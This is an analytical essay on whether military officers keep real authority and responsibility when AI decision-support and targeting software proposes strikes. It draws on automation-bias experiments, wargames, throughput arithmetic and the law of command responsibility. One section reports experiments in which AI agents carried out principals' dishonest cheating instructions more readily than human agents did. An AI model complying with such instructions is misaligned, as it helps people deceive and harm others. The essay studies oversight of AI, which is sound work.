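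Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, and the civilians did so in 9 per cent. The figures were about 8 and 18 per cent when counting only rounds where the advice was wrong and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Unlike the civilians, the cadets also changed their answers more readily when the adviser had been tested thoroughly.

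Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that training had reduced automation bias without reducing algorithm aversion. The 45 per cent figure looks doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are about as large as the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. If they did count all those rounds, participants who were right from the start and whom the AI agreed with may have been counted as rejecting its advice. This problem would not undermine the figures for automation bias, because the cadets were better at the task, so wrong advice would have contradicted them more often and given them more chances to be misled.

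This is the best evidence so far about future officers, and it suggests that automation bias isn't a fixed feature of the human mind. It doesn't show that military training explains the cadets' results, because the cadets were also all American, mostly men, and at a selective academy, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove what made the difference.

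The task also leaves out much of what makes an officer's position difficult. It didn't test whether people fail to act when the AI reports nothing, so it doesn't cover an officer who never sees the video of flour. Participants also didn't have time to get used to a system that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Improving the software could therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch, even while it reduces their number.

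The experiment in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* is closer to targeting. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to others nearby. The AI's advice swayed their decisions, and they felt less responsible when they had it. They were weighing lives rather than comparing wing shapes, so there was often no right answer to check the AI against. However, they were cadets in a simulation. *Robots in the moral loop* points out that most research on machines and moral decisions has used short encounters and either-or choices, while real decisions usually allow something in between. For example, the officer with four minutes could ask for another image, send a patrol or wait for the trucks to leave.

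Explanations might help people evaluate an AI's recommendations. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study of military decisions in which features that explained the AI's recommendations made people less averse to them and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. But reducing aversion is useful only when the recommendation is good. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. To test an explanation properly, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and see whether the explanation helped people reject them.

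### Staff officers with a language model

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In one, trained officers on a course for army headquarters staff played a wargame set in the Pacific. After an early phase, their team got access to Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o, and immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour of play to notice. Even then, one officer defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

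Wilcox and Metcalf call this anchoring, meaning that the first proposal people see holds their thinking near it. That seems a fair description, but a general's bad first draft might have had the same effect, and no second team worked from a human draft for comparison. One remark by one officer also can't show how common the attitude is. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". It does show that professional training doesn't make an officer immune to anchoring, and that the error can persist after people have found the flaw.

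The other exercise supports their argument less well. New army strategists had to propose a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor the AI mentioned Taiwan until the person running the exercise brought it up. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent. But Taiwan is a familiar subject in relations between China and the United States, and the students missed it too. The students' final proposal was also much less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so at least on that point they didn't simply accept its advice.

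### Setting a goal and leaving the rest to a machine

Commanders also instruct machines, and how they do so can affect their own honesty. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. In one task, the machine reported a die roll, and higher numbers earned more money. Some participants gave the machine explicit rules. Others chose examples for it to learn from, or set a general goal between honesty and profit.

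People asked for more cheating when they could choose examples or set a goal than when they had to spell out what the machine should do. *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that this happened whether or not participants had a choice about delegating. This is probably because a goal lets people benefit from a lie without telling the machine to lie. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

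This is awkward for mission command, which also asks commanders to set the aim and leave out the method. A commander who tells a targeting system to find as many valuable targets as possible never has to tell it to check them less carefully. The experiments don't show that officers would behave like this. The participants were playing for money, whereas officers give orders that are recorded and can face trial for them. But officers are also under pressure that a die-roll experiment can't reproduce, and a goal such as "more targets" is easier to defend afterwards than an order to skip a check.

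Human subordinates offer some protection because they can refuse. A captain whose colonel wants the column across "whatever it takes" may ask what that includes, and the colonel then has to spell it out or back down. Köbis and colleagues also gave human agents instructions to cheat, and they were much less likely than machines to carry out fully dishonest ones. Explicit prohibitions written for the particular task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

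## Does human authority survive when the judgement is made by a system?

An officer who accepts bad advice may still have authority over the strike, just as a careless judge still has authority over the trial. Experiments on how people take advice therefore can't settle whether the officer is in charge. That depends on how much a person must do to count as having decided, and writers on military AI disagree about this. Some expect human authority to matter more than ever, others think only its outward form will survive, and some doubt that much has changed since commanders first had staffs.

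### Machines predict and people judge

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. According to Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university, they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as what a building contains, and judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome matters.

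Their reasoning comes from economics. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), gives the example that people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. In the same way, software has made predictions cheap, and for each one someone has to decide what the outcomes are worth, so demand for judgement should rise.

The officer's case shows why a prediction isn't enough to decide whether to strike. Suppose the software gives an 87 per cent chance that the building is a weapons store. If the officer thinks bombing a bakery is five times as bad as destroying a store is good, the strike is worth making on average, because the expected gain (0.87 × 1) is larger than the expected loss (0.13 × 5, or 0.65). If the officer thinks it is ten times as bad, the expected loss is 1.3 and the officer should refuse, even though the software's figure is the same. In *The More Dismal Science*,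 Lindsay (2024) describes the highest judgement of this kind as deciding "what is worth killing and dying for", which he thinks AI can't do.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies to automate supply and administration, where data are plentiful and the aims are clear. They expect people to keep their advantage in strategy and command, where data are scarce and the aims are disputed. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but require difficult judgements, so people have to guide the software and check its output. The dangerous combination is a clear aim with poor data, as when a weapon has precise instructions about what to attack but can't reliably recognise the target.

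Software can't rank options without some weighting of what matters. The planning system in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* compares plans by their chance of success, expected damage and reliability, then recommends the "optimal" one. Suppose plan A has a 90 per cent chance of success and would lose 20 per cent of the force, while plan B has an 80 per cent chance and would lose 5 per cent. If each point of losses counts half as much as a point of success, A scores 80 and B scores 77.5. If losses count as much as success, A scores 70 and B scores 75, so the ranking reverses even though the predictions are the same. Whoever chose the weight has made a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, and a commander who sees only the ranking may not know what it was.

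Commanders could choose the weights themselves. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would have software rank targets by criteria the command has set beforehand, such as how critical a target is and how long the opportunity will last. A person would still have to approve any recommendation that could affect weapons. Setting the criteria in advance keeps the judgement human but moves it away from the officer on duty. Goldfarb and Lindsay foresaw in their 2020 essay that when people can specify a judgement in advance, one act of judgement can govern many cases, and power tends to concentrate at the top. They think war is usually too varied for judgements to be specified this way, so they expect junior soldiers to need more judgement as well.

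Economics gives only limited reassurance that human judgement will remain important as prediction improves. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgement support each other only as long as judgement isn't too difficult. In complex settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it lets organisations automate the decision. Even where demand for judgement rises, armies may not supply it.

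### Authority in form only

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop Clausewitz's coup d'oeil by making decisions for themselves and lose it if they stop, so they expect fewer commanders to have it. An officer who accepts a recommendation without working through the problem misses some practice, becomes worse at spotting errors, and so has more reason to accept the next recommendation. After some years the army may have officers who hold full legal authority but have little ability to exercise it.

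Other writers describe the same loss. The Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns that automation bias makes leaders less likely to use or maintain their own judgement. Defence Connect's *From aye, aye to AI* argues that officers who work out a decision from doctrine make the judgement their own because they have to reconstruct the situation. A language model can give them an answer without that effort, so that "the human ratifies a decision they never had to understand".

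Brittain-Hale and Soldaat add two dangers that an individual officer could do little about. The first is that armies may come to rely on similar models, which would make their staffs think more alike. An enemy who discovered a trick that fooled one staff might then be able to use it on every staff with the same model, whereas staffs with different habits probably wouldn't all fall for it. The second is that designers build political choices into a system, where commanders can't see them. The weight on losses in the planning example is one such choice.

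As evidence of automation bias, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones, 60 to 80 per cent of the time. But the West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues seldom followed wrong AI advice. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, whereas comparable civilians agreed by a margin of about 27 points. Deference evidently varies with the people and the task, so nobody can assume that officers will approve proposals without scrutiny.

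However, the cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so its results don't show whether officers' judgement decays over a career, which is what concerns Brittain-Hale and Soldaat. An army could investigate this by having its officers plan without software once a year and comparing the results over time. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to write out their reasoning, colleagues to argue against the software's proposals, and headquarters to be able to work without the software. These remedies make sense only if officers can keep their judgement while using the software, so the decay is a risk that armies can reduce.

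### Agency shared between people and machines

Both of these views treat the person and the machine as separate, and ask which of them makes the judgement. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, argues instead that agency, which she understands as the capacity to decide and act, arises from how people and machines work together. She places each way of working together on a line with human agency at one end and machine agency at the other.

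Bode argues against military planners' habit of listing what people and machines are each best at and dividing the work accordingly. This treats these strengths as fixed, but giving a machine part of a job changes what is left for the person. If software monitors the video and the officer monitors the software, the officer's new job is to stay alert for rare errors, which people do badly.

Armies can use Bode's approach to decide where on the line they want each task to be. She suggests that machine dominance may be less of a problem in data processing than in target nomination. An army that mapped its own practices might find that it had tightened the approval of strikes while letting machines choose what to nominate. Bode calls a person at the very end of such a process potentially "ornamental", someone who makes it look as though people are in control without affecting the result.

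The objection is that answering for a death can't be shared in the way agency can. If an army's map puts a strike 70 per cent of the way towards machine agency, the officer still owes a full explanation to the family of a baker killed in it. Bode recognises this difficulty. International law is built around human responsibility, and she warns that the officer may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and an officer in this position absorbs the blame for decisions they had little part in.

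But Bode also points out that machine agency isn't really separate from people, because designers made choices about the software and others labelled the data it learned from. An army's map would be much more useful to the baker's family if it replaced "the machine" with the names of those people. It would also need a separate entry for each part of the work, because an officer with full power to refuse a strike may have no control over which buildings the system suggests as targets.

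### Staffs have always framed the choice

Long before computers, staff officers decided what their commanders would see. The US Army's *Staff Officers Field Manual* (1940) told the staff to bring to the commander's attention "matters which require his action", and to prepare tentative plans for things that might happen. Lerch (1942) went further in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, arguing that a staff officer should study a problem and present a solution so complete that the commander only has to approve or disapprove it. Lerch, a colonel, disliked the tendency to bring difficult problems to the chief in pieces.

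A commander whose staff followed Lerch's advice was in much the same position as the officer in the operations room. Computers aren't new to this work either. *Stop Saying “AI”* dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees. Someone might argue that if commanders kept their authority through all of this, they can keep it now.

Commanders could ask what their staff had left out, and could dismiss an officer who misled them, which gave them some protection when the staff framed a choice badly. Comparing a staff to software depends on whether commanders can still do anything similar.

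Questioning these systems has become easier than critics often suppose. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes planning software that staff could question and correct in ordinary language, for example by telling it to approach from another direction or to give more weight to the safety of their own troops. In one of the paper's invented scenes, the enemy jams a major's communications and the software offers three new plans, ranked by expected success. The major asks how the top two differ and gets a clear answer, but concentrates on those two because their scores are much higher. If the third plan had some merit that the score left out, the major never asked the question that would have revealed it.

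An answer also has to justify the judgement. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) think it is necessary but insufficient for a database to trace each output to its sources, because "data citation is not moral reasoning". The officer might learn that the software gave most weight to an intercepted call and still not know why the call justified putting the neighbours at risk. A human analyst might not have a good answer either, but the officer can ask the analyst to defend the risk and judge from the reply whether the analyst had considered it.

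Blame is the bigger difference between an analyst and software. An analyst who leaves out the video of flour may lose a promotion and lie awake thinking about the people in the bakery. Knowing this beforehand gives the analyst a reason to check again. Software has no career to lose, and although its maker can lose a contract, that probably wouldn't happen over one building.

People may also blame software that can't be held responsible. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, write about decisions to start wars, but their worry applies to single strikes too. They say that users who mistake a language model's fluent output for reasoned, ethical judgement may treat the model as responsible and let themselves "off the moral hook". Erskine and Miller think such models have no capacity for judgement, but the danger would remain even if a system reasoned very well, because it still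 couldn't be demoted or sued, or feel shame.

An army can restore some of this by making one staff officer answerable for each proposal, as if that officer had written it. Lerch's doctrine already requires something similar, since the staff officer presents a finished solution as their own work. This would work as long as the officer had time to examine the proposal in detail. Otherwise the army would only have shifted the blame for the system's errors to the staff officer.

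### Better decisions with a machine's help

The case for decision support starts from the weaknesses of unaided commanders. They remember selectively, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and get tired. According to US Army planning guidance, exhausted commanders start leaving out instructions their staffs need as an operation goes on. Under the same guidance, a commander who has very little time can have the staff develop a single plan, often one the commander picks by intuition. Software could compare many possible plans before the commander chooses one, draw diagrams that make a complicated situation easier to picture, and use commanders' pulse or reaction times to warn them that they need sleep. On this view, software should train and sharpen a commander's intuition and leave the decision to the commander.

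Experiments by the US Air Force support part of this. In one, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48 per cent were viable and tactically valid, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Machines were up to 90 per cent faster, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans passed. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* describes the gain in speed as a change from minutes, or tens of minutes, to tens of seconds. An earlier experiment in the series gave more mixed results. Henley's (2025) *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. But Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* notes that some of those plans weren't viable.

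These are large improvements, and a commander who ignored them would put people's lives at risk. Human authorship doesn't make up for a plan that fails half the time. The 97 per cent figure is for the best system, so a headquarters that bought a worse one would do less well. A tactically valid plan can still send aircraft to a bakery if the records it relies on are wrong.

Improving a decision is also different from keeping authority over it. Someone who lets a better chess player choose every move will win more games, but the other player is making the decisions. The software could help commanders keep authority too, because producing a plan in two minutes instead of 19 leaves 17 minutes to question it. A headquarters could use that time to find out why one plan ranked first, or to approve more plans.

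### What speed does to checking

Armies value targeting software partly because it needs so few people. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using 20 people and the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what can happen to checking when output grows and staff numbers don't.

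Suppose twenty reviewers each work ten hours, or 12,000 minutes in total. If they receive 1,000 proposed strikes in that time, they have 12 minutes for each. If they receive 5,000, they have 2.4 minutes. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the proposals are wrong in both cases, and that reviewers catch half of the errors at the slower pace but only a tenth at the faster one. Then 25 of the 50 errors get through at the slower pace, and 225 of the 250 at the faster one.

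The reviewers catch 25 errors in both cases. With five times as many proposals, there are 200 more errors, so the number that end in strikes rises from 25 to 225. Half of that increase comes from the larger number of proposals, since 125 errors would get through even if reviewers still caught half. The other half comes from reviewers rushing and catching a smaller share of the errors.

| Invented case | Minutes per check | Errors proposed | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
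|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 proposals, 20 reviewers | 12 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 5,000 proposals, 20 reviewers | 2.4 | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| 5,000 proposals, 100 reviewers | 12 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 5,000 proposals, only 1 per cent wrong | 2.4 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 5,000 proposals, reviewers check only 500 that software flags | 24 | 250 | 100 | 150 |

A commander might still prefer the faster pace. If reviewers never reject a sound proposal, it produces 4,750 sound strikes instead of 950, and the share of approved strikes that are wrong rises only from 2.6 to 4.5 per cent. However, the number of wrongly bombed buildings is nine times as high.

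The most doubtful assumption is about how far the catch rate falls. Someone with a clear, recent photograph might recognise a school in ten seconds, so 2.4 minutes would be enough. If the only evidence is an old record, as was reportedly the case at Minab, 12 minutes is no better than 2.4. Extra time helps when reviewers have access to evidence that takes a while to examine, such as hours of video.

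Holding the error rate at 5 per cent probably understates the errors at the faster pace, because planners tend to use their best-supported targets first. If 8 per cent of the additional 4,000 proposals were wrong, 333 of the 370 total errors would get through. Averages also hide changes in a reviewer's performance over a ten-hour shift. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a finite resource that overload and fatigue use up, so a reviewer may do much worse in the last hour than in the first.

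Better software changes the result a great deal. If only 1 per cent of the 5,000 proposals were wrong, 45 errors would get through, still more than the 25 at the slower pace, even though the software makes a fifth as many errors per proposal. To bring the total down to 25, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.6 per cent. It matters little here if reviewers grow careless with accurate software, which is a common worry. At an error rate of 1 per cent, reviewers who caught nothing would let through 50 errors instead of 45. But at that rate 20 people are working for ten hours to stop five strikes, and it would be odd to say that their judgement controls the campaign.

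Software could also direct reviewers' attention. Suppose it flags 500 of the 5,000 proposals as doubtful, and these include 200 of the 250 errors. If the same 20 reviewers check only the flagged proposals, they have 24 minutes for each. If they catch half of the errors in those proposals, 150 errors in total get through instead of 225, but nobody looks at the other 4,500 proposals.

Hiring 80 more reviewers would save 100 buildings from being struck in error, and cutting the number of proposals from 5,000 back to 1,000 would save 200. Annett and Giordano say that human commanders are valuable partly because they can adjust the pace of decisions. In this example, the person who chooses between 1,000 and 5,000 proposals has eight times as much influence over the number of mistaken strikes as all 20 reviewers combined have at either pace. If the pace was set only because the software produced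 5,000 proposals and staff felt they had to clear them, then no person made the most important decision of the day.

### Four tests of real authority

A signature shows little about whether a person has authority over what a system proposes, so we need to ask whether the person can set the aim, know what is being done, refuse without unusual difficulty or penalty, and change the outcome. These four questions cover most of the disputes above.

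Setting the aim includes setting the weights, because a system that ranks plans by success alone serves a different aim from one that also counts losses. Writing down criteria beforehand, as in the Brazilian proposal, is a good start. The commander should then change a weight and see whether the ranking changes as expected. If a commander doubles the weight on danger to civilians and the software still lists the same 12 buildings in the same order, either none of the strikes put civilians at risk or the weight has very little effect. Setting the aim also includes setting the pace, for the reason the invented figures show.

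An officer can know what is being done without understanding how the software works inside. Wood and Rebera argue that people with good judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. In their example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer looks at the footage, sees no weapon and takes the matter no further. The reviewer doesn't know why the software made the mistake, and doesn't need to, because the footage could show that it was wrong. So a useful question for the officer is "What would this building look like if it weren't a weapons store, and has anyone checked?" If the officer can't answer, they are approving a description, and may not know what they are doing to the people in the building.

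Weighing the danger of leaving weapons intact is part of the officer's job, but disagreeing with the system can also bring extra paperwork or a worse performance report. An army can even out the paperwork by requiring a reason for every decision, including approvals, though this leaves less time for checking. It is harder to change how superiors treat officers who disagree. It would help to look up what happened to the last ten officers who refused a proposal, particularly those who turned out to be wrong. If they all changed jobs within the year, their successors will have noticed and may be reluctant to refuse.

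An officer may be free to refuse a target and still be unable to change the outcome. As Wood and Rebera point out, putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person can intervene when it matters. If one officer rejects a building as a target and it reappears an hour later on another officer's screen with no record of the refusal, the first officer has only delayed the strike. A refusal should stay on the building's record until someone answers the reason for it.

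One person rarely meets all four tests. A general may set the aim and the pace without knowing about any particular building, while the officer who knows about the building can't change the aim. Armies have always divided authority like this, and it can work if the officer can report a problem and the general has to respond. It fails when the general assumes that officers check the targets and the officers assume that somebody senior has approved how the software picks them.

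An officer who meets all four tests may still accept every proposal, because none of them is bad. To find out whether the officer would stop a bad one, armies could slip proposals they know to be wrong into the queue during an exercise and count how many the officers stop, first with 12 minutes per proposal and then with 2.4. The results would also replace the invented catch rates with real ones. Some of the planted errors should be impossible to find from the on-screen summary, such as a bakery whose deliveries appear only in video that the software didn't select. Officers who stop all the other errors but miss these have authority over the proposals they see, but very little over what the software leaves out.

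## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require of human commanders?

Suppose the building was a bakery, and the strike killed the baker and two customers. The officer approved it on the strength of a misleading summary. The engineers who built the software had never heard of the building, and the general who brought it into service didn't know about the strike. They all contributed to the deaths, but each can truthfully say that they didn't know this would happen. If it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

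### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. When an ordinary machine fails, we blame the manufacturer if the operator followed the manual, and the operator if they didn't. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it works by, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, and he concluded that nobody has enough control over a learning machine.

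Robert Sparrow, who later wrote *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* with Henschke, applied the idea in 2007 to weapons that choose their own targets. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To fight a war justly, we must be able to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned that the weapon might choose wrongly, or if its choices go beyond what they could predict.
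3. The commanding officer isn't responsible for choices that the officer could neither control nor predict.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Sparrow compared an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is independent enough to be outside a commander's control but not mature enough to take the blame.

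The opening premise is stricter than it looks. Gusts of wind sometimes carry shells into houses, and few people conclude that artillery is always immoral. The premise about the commanding officer is the weakest when applied to decision support. Sparrow's officer can't intervene after launching the weapon, whereas the officer in the operations room could have refused. That officer lacked knowledge, but ignorance excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. If the video of flour was one click away and there was time to watch it, the officer is to blame for not looking. If the video wasn't available on the screen, we have to ask who designed it that way.

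Critics of the argument usually point to something people did earlier, such as deploying the system. If you let a dog that bites run loose in a playground, you are to blame when it bites a child, even though you couldn't predict which one. In the same way, a general who knows that a system is unpredictable can't use that as an excuse. This reply works only if the general had reason to distrust the system. A general who had tested it for a year and found it more accurate than the analysts did nothing obviously wrong by using it.

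Commanders may also know the risk quite precisely. In the invented case of 5,000 proposals, the commander couldn't have known which 225 buildings would be struck in error, but could have known roughly how many there would be. Given that knowledge, not knowing which people would die is a poor excuse. But if the risk had been very small and the purpose important enough, the commander might have been justified in accepting it. Then nobody would have done wrong and nobody would be to blame, just as nobody is to blame when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. The gap argument is persuasive partly because it treats such cases like those in which a wrongdoer escapes blame.

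People also designed the process, and that design is the most useful place to look in the bakery case. Someone chose the two images, the four-minute limit and the number of reviewers, but each choice may have been reasonable by itself. The engineer may have shown two images because analysts could ask for more, while headquarters may have set four minutes because it assumed the screen showed everything important. An army can prevent such mismatches by making one person responsible beforehand for how the parts fit together. If it names someone only after people have died, that person will look like a scapegoat and may actually be one.

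### Blame and the duty to repair

The baker's daughter may want the people who did wrong to answer for it, and she may also want somebody to pay for the funeral and rebuild the shop. In *Proxy Responsibility*, the philosopher Miguel Garcia-Godinez calls the first blame responsibility, which concerns what someone has done, and the second task responsibility, which covers duties still to be carried out, such as paying compensation.

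He is writing about people who act through proxies. A proxy action consists of two events. The principal authorises something, and the proxy carries it out. Both do their part intentionally, so both can be to blame. For example, if an owner sells a defective house through an estate agent, and both knew or should have known about the defect, we can blame both. Like the members of a gang that kills someone, each is to blame for the whole thing rather than half of it, unless they have an excuse such as ignorance that wasn't their fault.

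Compensation works differently because it depends on what the principal authorised. If the proxy stays within the authorisation, the principal counts as the author of the action and must compensate for the damage. If the proxy goes beyond it, the proxy counts as the author and must compensate for the damage, though the principal may also be liable for poor supervision.

Garcia-Godinez, like Ludwig, holds that a proxy has to be able to act intentionally. He says that a dog can't be a proxy, because nobody can authorise it to do anything. If it bites someone, the owner pays because they own the dog, not because the bite counts as the owner's act. If software is like the dog in this respect, the army fairly clearly has to compensate the baker's daughter, because it owns the system. The company that supplied the software can be a proxy, and may owe compensation too. Garcia-Godinez gives the example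 of an IT company that introduces AI as a subcontractor and breaks data protection rules.

When a human proxy makes a terrible mistake, the victim's family can question both the proxy and the commander, but with software they can question only the commander. On this account, the commander is to blame only for his or her own wrongdoing, such as trusting a system that had already failed in tests, because blame isn't divided into shares that could pass from the software to the commander. The account therefore doesn't cover proxies that can't be blamed. It treats them as property, and the commander's blame as that of any careless owner.

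A future machine might qualify as a proxy if it could act intentionally. Garcia-Godinez understands accountability as the capacity to give reasons that justify or explain one's actions, and a machine might become quite good at that. The baker's daughter would probably not be satisfied, because she wants an answer from somebody who can regret what happened.

Since nobody can authorise a crime, the account also has the awkward result that the state isn't the author of a soldier's war crime. By contrast, international law makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Garcia-Godinez could reply that he doesn't mean to replace other kinds of liability, such as an employer's liability for its staff. But families would then have to rely on those in the worst cases.

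### Commanders and their subordinates' crimes

Although states can pay compensation, only individuals can be imprisoned. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts can convict commanders of crimes they neither committed nor ordered.

The best-known early case is General Tomoyuki Yamashita's. He took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, and over the following months those forces killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. After the war an American military commission tried him for failing to control his troops, without accusing him of ordering the killings or taking part in them. His lawyers argued that American attacks had wrecked his communications and that he hadn't known about the killings. The commission convicted him in December 1945, the US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946. Justice Frank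 Murphy objected in dissent that the United States was judging Yamashita's command by disorganisation that American forces had largely caused.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the commission convicted Yamashita because he must have known or simply because he was in charge. The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, has a clearer rule. Under Article 28, a military commander is responsible for crimes that forces commit because the commander failed to control them properly, if three conditions hold:

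- The commander had effective control of the forces, meaning a real ability to direct them and not just a higher rank.
- The commander knew that they were committing crimes or about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander didn't take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, to punish them or to report them to the authorities.

Yamashita's lawyers would have had more grounds for a defence under this rule. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how little he could do about troops fighting in another country. The United States hasn't joined the court, but it accepts that commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes.

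### A subordinate that commits no crime

Treating the software as the officer's subordinate doesn't make Article 28 apply, because the article requires a crime and software can't commit one. Bombing a bakery by mistake isn't a war crime in itself. Whether it is one depends on what a person intended or knew, and no court has found that software intends anything. Other parts of the article do seem to fit, since the officer could have switched the software off, may have seen reports of its errors, and kept using it. The duty to punish subordinates makes no sense for software, although an army can withdraw a faulty system.

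We could instead treat the officer as the subordinate and the general as the commander. The officer is a person and can commit crimes, but an officer who honestly believed that the building held weapons probably hasn't committed one. In that case there is no crime for which the general could be responsible as commander, and Article 28 wouldn't apply even if the general had bought a faulty system, dismissed half the reviewers and demanded five times as many strikes.

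The doctrine still applies when people in the chain of command commit crimes. If officers approve strikes they know are unlawful and cite the ranking as an excuse, a general who hears about it and does nothing is liable in the usual way.

Governments could change the law so that commanders answer for harm done by systems that they should have known were dangerous. This would be a new offence rather than a new use of the old one, because the commander would be guilty even if no one else had committed a crime. It would also need a safeguard to meet Murphy's objection. An enemy can jam a radio link or feed a system false data, and it would be unfair to convict a commander for the resulting confusion.

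### Proving what the officer knew

Prosecutors might charge the officer directly, but they would have to prove the officer's state of mind. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and it makes it a crime to *intentionally* direct an attack at civilians. The officer intended to hit a weapons store, not a bakery. Like Anscombe, the law takes account of what the officer thought they were doing, to the extent that an honest mistake of fact can be a defence.

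Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Some international judges, notably at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, have accepted recklessness as enough, and the UN mission that investigated the strike on the school in Minab also relied on it. But prosecutors still have to show that the officer knew about the risk.

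Targeting software records evidence of what an officer knew about the risk, which can help either the prosecution or the defence. If the screen showed 87 per cent, the officer knew there was a 13 per cent chance of hitting something else, and a prosecutor could use that record. The officer can reply that the army had approved strikes at 85 per cent and that analysts without the software do worse. If the court accepts this, the officer knew the risk but had a reason to take it.

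A warning on the screen would strengthen the prosecution's case if the log showed that the officer had opened it. Suppose instead that only an assistant, who couldn't stop the strike, saw the warning, and the officer didn't know about the risk. Prosecutors can't convict the officer by relying on what the assistant knew, or convict the assistant by relying on the officer's power to stop the strike.

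This gives officers an incentive to read only the summary and keep an honest belief that the target is lawful, because the full video may show them something that could later be used to convict them. The laws of war are meant to prevent this by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A state that breaks this rule is responsible for the breach, but carelessness in checking isn't a separate war crime under the Rome Statute.

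A superior can be guilty because they *should* have known about a subordinate's crime, but there is a crime only if the subordinate had a guilty state of mind. In a case like the bakery, if the officer was merely careless, both the officer and the superior may be innocent.

Armies can still punish carelessness as a breach of duty. After American forces struck a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. General Votel, who would later accept responsibility for the raid in Yemen, explained that the term "war crime" usually refers to intentional acts. Rebecca Crootof, who blames the Pentagon rather than AI for the Minab strike, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for "war torts". These are serious violations of the laws of war that may occur without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. Her proposal would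 help the baker's daughter get compensation, but it wouldn't identify a person to blame.

### Meaningful human control

All these doctrines apply after people have died. Campaigners and philosophers have also tried to say what armies must arrange beforehand, and since about 2013 their usual answer has been "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly in 2018, with two conditions they called tracking and tracing.

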